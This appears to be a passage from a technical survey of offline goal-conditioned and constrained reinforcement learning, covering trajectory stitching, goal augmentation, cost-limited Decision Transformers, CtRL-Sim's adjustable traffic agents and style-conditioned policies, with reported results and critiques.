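In the example, the merged policy goes right from A half the time and always continues from B to C, so it reaches C on half its trips from A, although no recorded actor went from A to C. A test of combinatorial generalisation compares a policy's success on start-goal pairs drawn from the merged policy with its success on pairs drawn from single trajectories. A policy that can stitch does about equally well on both.

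With the merged policy's probabilities, the reweighting formula gives going right a probability of 0.5 × 1 / 0.5 = 1, which is correct. The recordings contain enough information to answer the request, but relabelling within each trajectory doesn't extract it.

### Tests that require stitching

D4RL's mazes were meant to test stitching, and imitation methods had done well on some of them. Ghugare and colleagues found that most of the starting states and goals paired in the tests also occur together in the training data, so a high score doesn't require stitching.

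New data were recorded in three point mazes and three ant mazes. Each group of actors stayed in its own region, with only a small overlap between regions, and the agents were tested on journeys from one region to another. The Decision Transformer and the smaller RvS network both performed poorly. In the point mazes, ten times as much data hardly improved the Decision Transformer, and adding layers had no effect.

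Some imitation policies succeeded for the wrong reason. In a toy environment with five states, 3 of 10 Decision Transformers completed a journey that required stitching. Those three had learned to go up from the starting state whatever the goal, which happened to be correct. The other seven had learned to go right whenever they received that journey's goal, wherever they were. When Ghugare and colleagues changed the data so that the correct action in the starting state depended on the goal, all ten failed. In an environment with seven states, the same kind of change reduced the number of successes from 10 to 0.

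A policy can therefore pass a stitching test while ignoring the operator's request. A better test uses several goals that require different first actions from the same start. The new maze data also partly address this problem. D4RL's actors often moved in a direction that depended mainly on their position, so the researchers randomised the starts and goals within each region.

### Borrowing goals from other trajectories

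Ghugare and colleagues also proposed a way to add the missing training example, called temporal data augmentation:

1. Before training, a clustering algorithm groups all the recorded states by distance.
2. For half of the training examples, the program picks a random state w from the same cluster as the original goal.
3. It replaces the goal with a state that comes later in w's trajectory.

The program can use the example "at A, asked for B, go right" to produce "at A, asked for C, go right", because the cluster around B also contains the start of the trips to C. The change takes about five lines of code and needs no value function. It improved RvS and the Decision Transformer on five of the six maze tasks.

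It also worked fairly well with images, although the distance between their pixels is a crude measure of how close two places are. RvS improved on all four image tasks and the Decision Transformer on three. In one of these tasks, the request was a return. Each recorded actor had collected one of two keys and earned one point, and the return requested at test time was two points.

The method can also produce goals that the recorded action doesn't lead to. Its proof assumes that nearby states are about equally easy to reach, and a wall breaks that assumption. If the original goal is on one side of a wall and w is on the other, the new goal may require a completely different route, but the policy still learns the recorded action as the correct one. The same error could occur with a robot arm if two states look almost identical but the gripper holds a cube in only one of them. *Bridging Supervised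 and Temporal Difference Learning with Q-Conditioned Maximization* (Lei, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) reports that a policy trained with temporal augmentation often produced paths that crossed walls.

Random goal swapping carries a greater risk because it doesn't check whether the trajectories come near each other. Yang and colleagues assume that every goal can be reached from every state, but acknowledge that the data may contain no route to a swapped goal. Their method weights imitation by advantage, which can limit the harm, whereas plain imitation would copy the actions for good and bad swaps equally.

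#### Imagining where the merged policy would go

Each use of temporal augmentation joins only two trajectories. Lawson, Sreenivas and colleagues (2026), in *Imagining Goals with Geometric Horizon Models for Policy Generalization*, removed this limit with an offline method called TD-Aug. It trains a model to generate a possible future state from a state and an action. Some of the training targets are recorded states, either the next one or a later one from the same trajectory. The others are the model's own predictions from a later recorded state.

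In the three-place example, the predictions from A come to include those from B, and therefore C. The same process can continue through any number of trajectories. The policy then learns by imitation, and half of its goals are imagined states.

The table gives success rates in percent on short recordings from OGBench's point mazes. The Monte Carlo version trains the generative model only on later states from the same trajectory. QRL is the distance-learning method from the previous section.

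| Maze | Imitation | With Monte Carlo goals | With TD-Aug | QRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 55 | 70 | 99 | 88 |
| Large | 26 | 28 | 97 | 89 |
| Giant | 0 | 0 | 54 | 54 |
| Teleport | 44 | 48 | 66 | 2 |
| Average | 31 | 37 | 79 | 58 |

Goals imagined from single trajectories helped little, so the gain depended on combining trajectories. A version of TD-Aug that used only the next recorded state and predictions from it averaged 45%, so the later recorded states mattered too. Augmentation by clustering averaged 50%. Lawson and colleagues had re-recorded these data so that each trip ended on arrival, because the original actors often stood idle after reaching their goals.

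In ant mazes with image observations, TD-Aug raised average success from 29% to 56%, though HIQL, which uses learned subgoals, reached 69%. In the robot arm experiments, each training recording contained one operation, such as moving a cube or pressing a button, while the test tasks needed several. TD-Aug raised success on these tasks from 13% to 52%, compared with 2% for HIQL.

TD-Aug still trains its policy by imitation, but it is closely related to value learning. Lawson and colleagues prove that with a perfect generative model and only imagined goals, the training is equivalent to imitation weighted by the merged policy's Q-function. Temporal-difference learning still carries information from C back through B to A, but it does so by training a model of future states instead of a Q-function, which would represent the same information as a number.

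### Conditioning on the best value

Lei and colleagues gave the policy an extra input. Their offline method, GCReinSL, learns π(a|s, g, Q), where Q is the probability of reaching the goal after the recorded action, with less weight on distant arrivals. It works in three stages:

1. A generative model estimates Q for the recorded actions.
2. The policy learns to predict each action from the state, the goal and Q. Expectile regression, the asymmetric penalty from implicit Q-learning (IQL), trains another output to predict the highest Q available for that state and goal.
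3. At deployment, the program feeds the predicted maximum back to the policy as its Q input.

The idea resembles R²CSL, which conditions on the highest recorded return at every step. The operator still chooses the goal, but the value is set automatically.

The explanation of why this allows stitching has a gap. Lei and colleagues use an example much like the one with A, B and C, and assign a probability of one half to reaching the goal after the correct action, which is the probability under the merged policy. But their generative model learns from goals within single trajectories, where the start and the goal never occur together. A model that fit those data perfectly would assign zero probability to reaching the goal after either action, so taking the maximum would not identify the correct one. The method's success in practice probably depends on how the network generalises between nearby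 states.

On the maze data that Ghugare's group recorded, GCReinSL improved both RvS and the Decision Transformer in every point and ant maze, and did better than temporal augmentation and goal swapping. A version that conditions on returns scored a total of 316.4 on six D4RL AntMaze data sets, compared with 126.3 for the Decision Transformer and 432.0 for IQL. These totals use the best score for each data set. They are weaker evidence of stitching because many of D4RL's test pairs of start and goal occur in its training data. *QHyer* (2026) also conditions on Q-values but estimates them differently, and it reached the goal in a medium AntMaze where the Decision Transformer failed.

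### Giving B and C similar representations

Another approach changes how the network represents states. In *Self-Predictive Representations for Combinatorial Generalization in Behavioral Cloning*, Lawson, Hugessen and colleagues (2025) observe that if the route from A to C passes through B, a robot at A should do the same thing whether the operator asks for B or C. A policy will do so if the network represents B and C similarly.

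Their offline method, BYOL-γ, trains the policy by imitation and adds a second loss:

$$L = f\big(\psi(\varphi(s_t), a_t),\ \varphi(s_{t+k})\big).$$

Here φ converts a state into a vector, ψ predicts the vector for the state k steps later, and f measures the error. The program draws k at random, favoring small values. Another term measures the error in predicting earlier states from later ones. The method has no value function, and each prediction uses a single trajectory, but trajectories can still influence one another because they share a representation.

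Across eight OGBench data sets, BYOL-γ averaged 35% success, compared with 26% for GCBC. Success rose from 3% to 19% on the short recordings from the large AntMaze, and from 29% to 51% in the medium HumanoidMaze. BYOL-γ made little difference in mazes where the agent observed images. Predicting only the next state gave the same average as GCBC, so the gain depended on predicting further ahead. The researchers tuned the weight of the second loss separately for each environment.

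Even with its gain in the large AntMaze, BYOL-γ remains far behind HIQL's 67%. Lawson and colleagues left methods that use subgoals out of their main comparison. They also moved the goals gradually further from the start. Once the distance exceeded the length of the recorded pieces, success fell for every method, though most slowly for BYOL-γ. No method reached the distant goals in the giant maze.

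### Whether stitching needs temporal-difference learning

The example with A, B and C depends on two trajectories passing through exactly the same place. Bortkiewicz, Pałucki and colleagues point out in *Is Temporal Difference Learning the Gold Standard for Stitching in RL?* (2025) that this rarely happens outside small environments. An ant walking on a sheet of paper often crosses its own path, but a fly in a room almost never does. When trajectories don't cross, even temporal-difference learning must rely on the network to treat similar states alike, and a Monte Carlo method might benefit from the same generalisation.

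They tested this online, with agents that collected 500 million steps of new experience during training. The agents picked up boxes on a grid and carried them to targets. Two tests separated different kinds of stitching:

- **Exact stitching.** In training, the agent moved boxes from one quarter of the grid to an adjacent quarter. In the test, it had to move them to the diagonally opposite quarter.
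- **Generalised stitching.** In training, some boxes were already on their targets. In the test, the agent had to move all of them.

On exact stitching with one box, a Q-network trained with temporal-difference learning was almost perfect, while two Monte Carlo methods did much worse in the test than in training. This supports the conventional view. But the Q-network's test success fell as the number of boxes rose, reaching 0% with four. It often moved one box towards the final quarter before the others had reached the adjacent quarter, which produced arrangements it had never seen in training.

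Both kinds of method did well on generalised stitching. Contrastive reinforcement learning, a Monte Carlo method, still performed well when it was trained to move three boxes and tested on four. The gap between training and test success was small for most methods in a test with three boxes. A larger value network narrowed the gap for both kinds, and Bortkiewicz and colleagues conclude that network size matters more than the kind of method.

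That conclusion fits generalised stitching better than exact stitching, which is closer to the definition Ghugare's group used. An agent that has learned to carry any misplaced box to a free target can move four boxes by repeating the same skill, without finding a new route. The result doesn't contradict the finding that larger Decision Transformers fail to stitch, because those models imitated fixed recordings, while the larger networks here estimated values for agents that kept collecting data. The box-moving study used only simple grids and had no separately trained policy.

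In offline tests, temporal-difference learning still appears to work better for some long routes. *Diffusion Subgoal Planning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduces a method that generates subgoals and performs competitively on OGBench's short recordings, but HIQL remains stronger in some ant and humanoid mazes, probably because its value function passes information about the goal from one trajectory to another.

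### Goals outside the recorded range

Stitching helps only if the recordings contain every part of the route. If an operator asks for a goal in a region that no actor ever visited, no combination of recorded pieces leads there, so the network has to generalize beyond the data.

Yang, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *What is Essential for Unseen Goal Generalization of Offline Goal-conditioned RL?*, began with a task in which a point moves across an empty plane. Most of the recorded trajectories and goals lay on the upper half of a circle with a radius of 10. The test goals lay all around that circle and around another with a radius of 20. Moving straight towards the goal is the best policy everywhere on the plane. Agents trained by plain imitation learned this policy from clean expert data and reached the new goals, but they failed when the data were noisy. Agents trained on the clean data with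 conservative Q-learning, which gives low values to actions missing from the data, stayed in the upper half.

The researchers then built 26 tasks with a simulated robot arm or hand, and 17 of them had starts or goals outside the training range. In one set, the recordings showed the arm pushing an object only on the right side of a tabletop, while the tests also used the left. The table gives average success rates in percent for offline methods.

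| Method | Within the range | Outside the range |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation without relabelling | 59.5 | 21.7 |
| Imitation with relabelling | 62.3 | 28.8 |
| Conservative Q-learning with relabelling | 68.7 | 46.5 |
| GOAT | 91.2 | 70.9 |

GOAT, the researchers' own method, weights imitation by advantage and discards low-advantage actions. It also gives more weight to state-goal pairs on which several value functions disagree, since disagreement suggests that those pairs are rare in the data. Weighting by advantage brought the largest improvement outside the range, 24.3 percentage points. GOAT almost always reached goals on the unrecorded side when it just had to move the arm, but succeeded only 25% of the time when it had to slide an object to distant targets.

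Yang and colleagues suggest that pessimism about unrecorded actions restricts generalisation. Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer (2026), in *Generalization in offline RL*, argue that the pattern of pessimism matters more than the amount. Their main test used a two-jointed arm whose shoulder could sit anywhere on a circle and whose hand had to reach the centre. Rotating the whole scene doesn't change which joint movements are best, so it shouldn't change the value function's estimates either.

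The researchers trained networks to copy deliberately pessimistic values for four shoulder positions, then tested them on other positions. When the pessimism was the same for all four positions, the test return was 0.99 out of a possible 1, even with values up to 10 points too low. When it differed between positions, the test return fell from 0.76 with very mild pessimism to 0.23 with the strongest.

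This may explain the result on the circle. A conservative method trained only on recordings from the upper half is pessimistic mainly about movements into the lower half, so its values lack the task's symmetry. However, Weltevrede and colleagues tested new positions drawn from the same distribution as the training positions, which is easier than reaching a goal twice as far away as any in the data.

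They also tried to restore the symmetry in offline training. They recorded the arm in one position, created rotated copies of the data, and penalised the policy whenever it chose different actions for the original and the copy. With poor recordings, this raised IQL's test return from 0.32 to 0.85, while training on the rotated copies without the penalty gave 0.61. The method requires someone to know the symmetry in advance. It could help a robot push objects on the unrecorded side of an empty table, but the mirrored actions could be wrong if that side contained an obstacle.

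## Several targets at once: traffic agents and safety limits

A driver should reach the destination, avoid other cars and stay on the road. A single return adds the rewards for all three, so an operator who asks for a lower return can't specify whether the driver should lose points by arriving late or by hitting something. Several systems therefore give the policy a separate target for each kind of reward or cost. An operator can then change one aspect of behaviour without changing the others, provided the training data contains the requested combination.

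### Why some combinations fail

With a target return R and a target cost C, the reweighting formula for conditioned policies becomes

$$\pi(a|s,R,C) = \beta(a|s)\,\frac{P(R,C|s,a)}{P(R,C|s)}.$$

The probabilities now refer to meeting both targets at once. Suppose 100 of 1,000 recorded trips arrived early and 600 never broke the speed limit. If arriving early and obeying the limit were unrelated, about 60 trips would have done both. But arriving early usually requires speeding, so the true number may be only three, or even zero.

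*Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Bai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extends Brandfonbrener's theorem on return conditioning to pairs of return and cost targets. The bound keeps its form, but coverage now means the share of recorded behaviour that had exactly the requested return and cost. Requests for a high return at a low cost tend to have the least coverage. The bound also limits only how far the cost can fall below the request, whereas an operator worries about a cost above it. The same reasoning should also give a bound on how far the cost can exceed the request, since it works by limiting how often an episode misses its targets at all.

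*Constrained Decision Transformer for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2023) describes the limit of what the data support as a reward frontier, the highest return among recorded episodes with a given cost. If the best episode with a cost of 10 earned 60 points, a request for 80 points at that cost lies above the frontier, and the network has to extrapolate. It might earn the 80 points but exceed the cost, or keep to the cost but earn less, and the operator can't tell in advance which will happen.

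### CtRL-Sim: simulated drivers with adjustable behaviour

Developers of self-driving cars test their software in simulators that replay recorded traffic. The replayed cars follow their recorded paths even if the car being tested pulls out in front of them. *CtRL-Sim* (Rowe, Girgis and colleagues, 2024) introduces simulated drivers that react to other cars, and testers can make these drivers more careful or more dangerous.

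Rowe and colleagues started from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a collection of short recordings of real traffic. The recordings show where each car went but not how its driver steered and accelerated. At each step, a program calculated which acceleration and steering angle would take the simulated car to its next recorded position, and a physics engine then moved the car. This produced states and actions for 134,150 training scenes. The researchers left out cyclists, pedestrians and any scene with traffic lights.

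The simulator also calculated three rewards for each car:

- **Goal.** The car earns 1 if it comes within a metre of the place where the recorded car ended up.
- **Other vehicles.** A collision costs 10 points. The car also earns up to 1 point per step for its distance from the nearest vehicle, with the full point at 15 metres or more.
- **Road edge.** Hitting the edge costs 10 points. The car earns up to 1 point per step for its distance from the edge, with the full point at 5 metres or more.

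The reconstruction was imperfect. In the test scenes, cars that followed the calculated actions reached their goals 87.3% of the time, collided 2.8% of the time and left the road 10.7% of the time. Some of these errors probably come from the simulation rather than the original drivers, so the labels are noisy, especially those for the road edge.

#### Tilting the predicted returns

At each step, a transformer receives the car's state and goal and predicts the three returns-to-go, then the action, then the car's future states. Predicting the future states is only an extra training task. CtRL-Sim predicts a new distribution of returns at every step instead of taking a target return from the operator. If the program samples from this distribution without changing it, the car drives like an ordinary driver in the data.

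To change the driver, the tester reweights the distribution before the program draws from it:

$$p'(G) \propto p(G)\,e^{\kappa G}.$$

Rowe and colleagues call this exponential tilting. Suppose the model predicts a 10% chance of a return of 0 and a 90% chance of a return of 1. With κ = −2, the chance of drawing the 0 rises to about 45%, and with κ = −5 to about 94%. With κ = 2 it falls to about 1.5%. The policy then chooses an action that fits the return drawn. Each of the three rewards has its own κ, so a tester can ask for a driver who stays on the road but is careless about other cars.

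A tester doesn't need to know the typical return in a given scene, because the tilt is relative to the model's prediction. The tilt can't select a return to which the model assigns zero probability. However, a tilt of −10 doesn't correspond to any particular collision rate, so the tester has to measure its effect. The program also draws the three returns separately, without checking whether they can occur together.

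#### Effects on driving and realism

Rowe and colleagues first let the model drive up to eight cars in each of 1,000 test scenes. A tilt of +10 on all three rewards lowered the collision rate from 5.8% to 5.3% and the off-road rate from 11.8% to 11.0%, while the share of cars that reached their goals stayed at 73%. A Decision Transformer conditioned on the highest returns in the data had the same collision and off-road rates as the tilted model, but only 63% of its cars reached their goals. Its targets probably conflicted, since the maximum distance reward requires staying at least 15 metres from all other vehicles, which is hard to do in traffic.

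To test a wider range of tilts, the researchers had the model control one car whose goal was close to another moving car, and varied one tilt at a time from −25 to 25. Collisions, off-road driving and goal reaching each changed fairly steadily in the expected direction. The researchers judged each tilt only by its own outcome, so it is unclear how often a driver that avoids collisions also fails to reach its goal.

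The Waymo recordings contain few crashes, which limits how dangerous the driver can become. Rowe and colleagues therefore fine-tuned the model on 3,577 scenarios from CAT, a program that picks a plausible path likely to hit another car. They mixed in ordinary scenes to preserve the model's ability to drive well. At a tilt of −25, the fine-tuned model caused 2.1 times as many collisions as the original and left the road 1.8 times as often.

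In another test, the model drove against a planner, another copy of the original model with a positive tilt. The table shows how often the two cars collided and the Jensen–Shannon distance between simulated and real driving, based on speed, turning rate, acceleration and the gap to the nearest vehicle. The distance is zero when the distributions are identical.

| Driver | Tilt | Collisions with planner (%) | Distance from real driving |
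|---|---|---|---|
| Original | −10 | 10.0 | 10.8 |
| Original | +10 | 8.7 | 10.3 |
| Fine-tuned | −10 | 33.8 | 17.4 |
| Fine-tuned | +10 | 18.5 | 12.6 |
| Fine-tuned | +50 | 12.8 | 15.6 |
| CAT | none | 61.4 | 18.7 |

Changing the tilt from +10 to −10 raised the original model's collision rate by only 1.3 percentage points, compared with 15.3 points after fine-tuning. The model had to be trained on examples of crashes before a tester could use the tilt to produce many of them.

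Strong tilts in either direction made the driving less realistic. For the fine-tuned model, the distance from real driving was 12.6 at a tilt of +10, 17.4 at −10, and 15.6 at +50, where the driving was unusually careful.

Fine-tuning made collisions more frequent across the whole range. Even at +50, the fine-tuned driver hit the planner more often than the original did at −10. These figures suggest that a tester who wants careful traffic should use the original, although Rowe and colleagues conclude that the fine-tuned model largely kept its ability to drive well.

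CAT caused the most collisions, but it fixes its car's path before the simulation starts, so the car can't react and the tester can't choose how aggressively it drives. Rowe and colleagues also showed 24 people videos of dangerous drivers generated by CtRL-Sim and CAT in the same scenes. The viewers found CtRL-Sim's driver more realistic in 123 of 271 pairs and CAT's in 69, with 79 ties.

### Constrained Decision Transformer: a return and a cost limit

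Most operators want as much reward as possible without exceeding a limit on harm. The standard formulation counts harm as a cost, such as one point for every step outside a safe area, and looks for

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}[R] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[C] \le b,$$

where R is the return of an episode, C its total cost and b the limit. The limit applies to the average cost, so a policy can satisfy it even if some episodes exceed it.

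Most offline methods for this problem fix the cost limit b before training and penalise estimated costs above it, so a new limit requires a new policy. Liu and colleagues point out that errors in cost matter more than errors in return. Overestimating every return by 5 points doesn't change which action ranks highest, but underestimating every cost by 5 points makes the policy break the limit.

The Constrained Decision Transformer (CDT) takes a target return and a cost limit as inputs. The program subtracts each cost the agent incurs from the limit. The model outputs a probability distribution over actions, and a term in the training loss keeps that distribution from becoming too narrow.

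To settle conflicts between the two targets, Liu and colleagues add deliberately mislabelled episodes to the data:

1. The program picks a cost limit at random, and a return above the reward frontier for that limit.
2. It finds the recorded episode with the highest return among those within the limit.
3. It adds a copy of that episode, labelled with the infeasible pair.

If the best episode within a limit of 10 earned 60 points at a cost of 8, the program might relabel it as 80 points at a cost of 10 by adding 20 to every return-to-go and 2 to every remaining cost. The network learns from this false label to give up the extra return and keep within the limit. A lucky episode could distort this procedure, so the program also filters out episodes with unusually high returns for their cost.

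#### Results with a fixed and a changing limit

The tests used five tasks in which a simulated car, drone or four-legged robot moves along a corridor or around a circle. The cost limit was 10. The table gives averages over the five tasks, with cost divided by the limit, so a cost above 1 is a violation.

| Policy | Return | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| CDT | 83.0 | 0.72 |
| CDT without the relabelled episodes | 85.0 | 1.54 |
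| CDT with a single predicted action | 86.0 | 4.55 |
| Decision Transformer with a cost input | 86.4 | 4.42 |
| Cloning of safe episodes only | 71.0 | 0.39 |

Adding a cost input did not keep the Decision Transformer within the limit. One task, in which the car runs along a corridor, accounts for much of the excess in the two worst rows. Without it, the average cost would be 1.30 for CDT with a single predicted action and 2.57 for the Decision Transformer, both still above the limit.

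Liu and colleagues then changed the limit without retraining. CDT's actual cost rose and fell with the requested limit and stayed below it. When they raised the limit beyond the highest cost in the data, the actual cost levelled off. A cloned policy that received the limit as an input did worse outside the recorded range, and its cost rose sharply on the corridor task with the car.

They also kept the limit fixed and raised the target return. Without the relabelled episodes, the cost kept rising until it exceeded the limit. With them, both return and cost levelled off, and the cost stayed within the limit. An operator can therefore set the target return too high without breaking the limit, at least on these tasks.

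Liu and colleagues recorded an agent while gradually raising its cost limit, then removed some episodes so that no combination of return and cost dominated. The resulting data suited the method, but few real recordings would cover the combinations so evenly.

Bai and colleagues retested CDT on 34 tasks, including driving and robots that push objects, with three limits for each task. On the five tasks from the original paper, CDT again stayed within the limit on average. It exceeded the limit on 11 of the other 29, reaching 3.45 times the limit in the worst case. These figures average over the three limits, so a policy that breaks the strictest one can still appear safe.

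*A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Miyaguchi and colleagues, 2025) plots CDT's actual cost against the requested cost. The actual cost exceeded the request on one task and stayed well below it on another. On a third task, it exceeded the request at some settings and was well below it at others.

### Matching a cost or staying below it

Part of the problem is that training teaches CDT to reproduce episodes with a cost of 10 when the input is 10, while an operator who sets a limit of 10 would be just as happy with a cost of 3. Su, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Boundary-to-Region Supervision for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, argue that a model shouldn't treat returns and cost limits as the same kind of input, because a return is a flexible target and a cost limit is a rigid boundary.

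Treating a limit as a target also wastes data. Few episodes have a cost close to any given limit, and the best safe behaviour may occur in episodes with much lower costs. Aiming at the limit is also risky, since a small error can exceed it. Su and colleagues illustrate this with a car that incurs a cost whenever its speed exceeds 10. A policy trained only on driving at exactly 10 kept going over the limit and correcting itself, while one trained on all the safe driving settled at a speed slightly below 10.

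Their method, Boundary-to-Region, removes every episode that exceeds the limit and relabels the rest so that each one starts with the full budget:

$$C'_t = C_t + \big(b - C(\text{episode})\big).$$

With a limit of 10, an episode with a total cost of 3 now starts with a label of 10 and ends with 7. The input then means "at most 10", and every safe episode is an example of obeying it. This makes the method more reliable, and it met the limit on 35 of 38 tasks. But the input is no longer adjustable, because the filter and the labels both depend on the limit. An operator who wants a different limit has to prepare the data and train again.

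Bai and colleagues' own method, RCDT, keeps the input adjustable. It gives more weight to episodes with high return and low cost. It also adds two terms to the loss, one that favours actions with high estimated value and one that penalises estimated cost. The penalty grows during training whenever the estimated cost is above a reference level. RCDT exceeded the limit on 5 of the 34 tasks, compared with 11 for CDT, and its average return on the driving tasks rose from 0.40 to 0.69.

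Neither added term depends on the limit the operator requests. In QT, a value term of this kind made the Decision Transformer follow requested returns less closely. The added terms here could likewise make the agent follow requested costs less closely, and results averaged over three limits wouldn't show this.

#### More than one limit

Conflicts become more common as the number of limits grows. *CORMA* (Ni, You and colleagues, 2026) sets three limits for simulated robots, on collisions or leaving a safe area, on moving too fast, and on moving too slowly. A version of CDT with an extra input for each cost broke at least one limit on each of the eight three-limit tasks.

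In CORMA the operator sets only the limits, and the program works out what return to ask for. A separate small network for each limit predicts the returns-to-go of recorded episodes that had a low cost of that kind and a high return. A further network, the router, assigns a weight αᵢ to each prediction, and the program draws the target return from their weighted product:

$$p(R) \propto \prod_i p_i(R)^{\alpha_i}.$$

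Suppose the collision network predicts a return of 80 and the speed network predicts 50. With equal weights and equal uncertainty, the product centres on 65. If the speed network's variance is a quarter of the other's, the centre moves to 56. Both values are above 50, so combining the predictions can still produce a target above what the stricter limit allows. The router would have to put nearly all the weight on the speed network to avoid this.

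CORMA kept within every limit on all eight of these tasks and on two others with two limits each. When Ni and colleagues replaced its separate networks with a single network that received all the costs, the modified version broke at least one limit on each of the ten tasks.

They also tested combinations of limits outside the range in the data, on a task where a drone flies in a circle. CORMA stayed within all three limits even for the combinations furthest from that range, while the other methods' violations grew with distance. Because this is a single task, the result is modest evidence that the approach handles new combinations in general.

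### Choosing the targets during deployment

Wachi and colleagues' method, Provably Lifetime Safe RL (PLS), trains a CDT policy offline and then keeps its weights fixed. Because actual costs will differ from requested ones, PLS learns the relationship by trying different targets during deployment. It searches for the pair of return and cost targets that gives the highest return within the operator's limit.

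This search can work because similar requests should produce similar errors. Write z for the pair of targets and J(z) for the average return and cost that result. Wachi and colleagues prove that, approximately,

$$J(z) \approx z + \frac{H^2}{\sqrt{n}}\,F(z) + \varepsilon(z),$$

where H is the episode length, n the number of recorded episodes, F a random function that is smooth under suitable conditions, and ε a small bias. The proof needs a nearly deterministic environment, data that cover the requested pair, probabilities that change smoothly with the request, and a network that can closely fit the ideal policy.

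PLS represents the unknown function with Gaussian processes. A Gaussian process is a statistical model that predicts the result at an untried setting along with an uncertainty, which is larger the further that setting is from any tried so far. The program works as follows:

1. It starts with a pair of targets already known to be safe.
2. It runs the policy with that pair, measures the average return and cost, and updates the two models.
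3. It marks another pair as safe if the highest plausible cost there is within the limit.
4. It tries the most uncertain safe pair that might help to mark others as safe.
5. Once little uncertainty remains, it switches to the safe pairs with the highest plausible return.

The third step assumes that the average cost can't change faster than a known rate as the targets change. If the limit is 20, the highest plausible cost at a tested pair is 14, and the cost can rise by at most 2 per unit of distance, then every pair within 3 units is safe.

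With probability at least 1 − Δ, every pair that PLS tries has an average cost within the limit, where Δ is a failure probability chosen in advance. With 100 candidate pairs and Δ = 0.05, PLS initially allows for errors of about four standard deviations, and this margin widens slowly with more trials. Wachi and colleagues also prove that, with the same probability, PLS eventually finds a pair whose return is close to that of the best safe pair.

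The safety guarantee holds only if the starting pair is safe, the assumed rate of change is high enough and the Gaussian process models the real costs well. Wachi and colleagues consider a safe starting pair easy to find, because an operator can request a low return and a low cost. However, their plots show that CDT's cost exceeded the requested cost on some tasks, which weakens this argument. Wachi and colleagues acknowledge that a few unsafe deployments may occur if the model is inaccurate. The guarantee applies to the average cost for each pair, so individual episodes can also exceed the limit.

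PLS kept the cost within a limit of 20 on all nine tasks, while CDT exceeded it on two. CDT users usually set the target return to the highest return in the data and the target cost to the limit. On the task where a four-legged robot runs in a circle, these targets led to a cost of 2.23 times the limit. PLS reduced the cost to 0.77 times the limit, and the return fell only from 0.47 to 0.41. On the hopper, the usual targets were too cautious, and PLS raised the return from 0.68 to 0.83, with a cost of 0.42 times the limit.

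PLS used the same network design and training settings as CDT, so these differences come mainly from the choice of targets. The real safety limit may be a poor target to give the agent, but finding a better one takes trial runs. The result is also limited by the quality of the policy trained offline, and Wachi and colleagues note that finding the best targets for a policy doesn't make it the best policy.

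### Requesting a limit and enforcing one

A limit given as an input changes the probabilities of actions but doesn't block any of them. If CDT's remaining budget reaches zero, the model receives a zero and predicts its next action in the same way, and that action may add to the cost. PLS makes violations less likely by choosing better requests, but it also depends on how the policy responds to them.

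A cost limit is also a limited way to state a rule. It can't require one event to come before another, and a budget of 20 permits 20 points' worth of harm at any time. Ansarifard, Mancanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Injection of LTLf Constraints in Autoregressive Reinforcement Learning Policies*, use temporal logic, a formal language for rules about whole sequences of events. One of their rules is

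$$G(\neg\,\text{bomb}) \wedge F(\text{goal}),$$

which means "never enter a cell with a bomb, and eventually reach a goal".

A standard procedure converts the rule into an automaton, a small machine that reads an episode step by step and accepts or rejects it. During training, the program samples episodes from the model and uses a smooth version of the automaton to estimate the probability p that they satisfy the rule. The loss combines this with ordinary imitation:

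$$L = \alpha\,(-\log p) + (1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{imitation}}.$$

In a test on a small grid with walls, bombs and three goals, an ordinary Decision Transformer hit a bomb in every episode, and values of α up to 0.4 changed nothing. At 0.6 the agent avoided the bombs but never reached a goal, which satisfies a rule that only forbids bombs. At 0.8 it avoided the bombs and reached a goal every time.

The method helped the Trajectory Transformer, a related model that predicts states and rewards as well as actions, much less. The share of episodes without a bomb rose from 35% to 53%, and the success rate for the full rule rose from 2% to 5%. The researchers do not explain the difference between the two models.

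Stating a rule formally therefore doesn't enforce it. The automaton affects the loss only during training, not the agent's actions afterwards, so the Trajectory Transformer could still enter a bomb cell in nearly half of its episodes. The operator also can't change the rule after training, because it isn't an input. CDT gives the operator more control over the rule after training, but the kind of rule it uses is less precise.

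Enforcing a rule requires a check while the agent acts. Constrained decoding, which Ansarifard and colleagues leave for future work, lets the model generate only sequences that the automaton could still accept. Shielding instead uses a separate monitor to block any action that might lead to an unsafe state. It can give strong guarantees, but it usually needs an explicit model of the environment, which an offline agent may not have. It also enforces only prohibitions, so it could keep the agent away from bombs but couldn't make it reach a goal.

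A simple monitor could count costs, as CDT's program already does, and stop the agent before the budget runs out. It would need to detect when the next action might exceed the budget. Stopping would also have to be safe, as it usually is for a warehouse robot but not for a car on a motorway.

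## Style labels: choosing how a task is done

A robot can cover the same distance upright or crouching, and a game opponent can win by attacking or by keeping out of trouble. Researchers call the manner of a behaviour its style, and an operator who wants a particular style needs a signal that describes it. Style-conditioned implicit Q-learning (SCIQL) uses a label such as "slow" or "low" as this signal. Petitbois, Portelas and Lamprier (2026) developed SCIQL at the games company Ubisoft and the University of Angers, and describe it in *Offline Reinforcement Learning of High-Quality Behaviors Under Robust Style Alignment*. The policy should keep to the requested style first, and earn as much reward as it can within that style.

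### Programs that label behaviour

Labelling recordings by hand is slow and expensive. Zhan, Tseng and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Calibratable Policies using Programmatic Style-Consistency*, instead used labelling functions, short programs that compute a label from a recording. One of these measured how far a basketball player ended up from the starting position and labelled the movement by that distance. The same program can test the trained policy. The researchers run the policy with a chosen label and count how often the program assigns that label to the resulting movement.

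Zhan and colleagues gave each trajectory a single label. This suits the distance a player covers, but many styles concern only part of an episode. Yang, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Diverse Policies Recovering via Pointwise Mutual Information Weighted Imitation Learning*, give the example of drivers who overtake on the left or on the right. Their driving differs only while they overtake, yet a label for the whole episode also marks the ordinary driving before it as "left" or "right". Yang and colleagues keep such labels but weight each recorded action by

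$$\frac{p(z|s,a)}{p(z)},$$

which compares how common style z is for that state and action with how common it is overall. If half the drivers overtake on the left, a move that only those drivers make gets weight 2 and ordinary driving gets weight 1.

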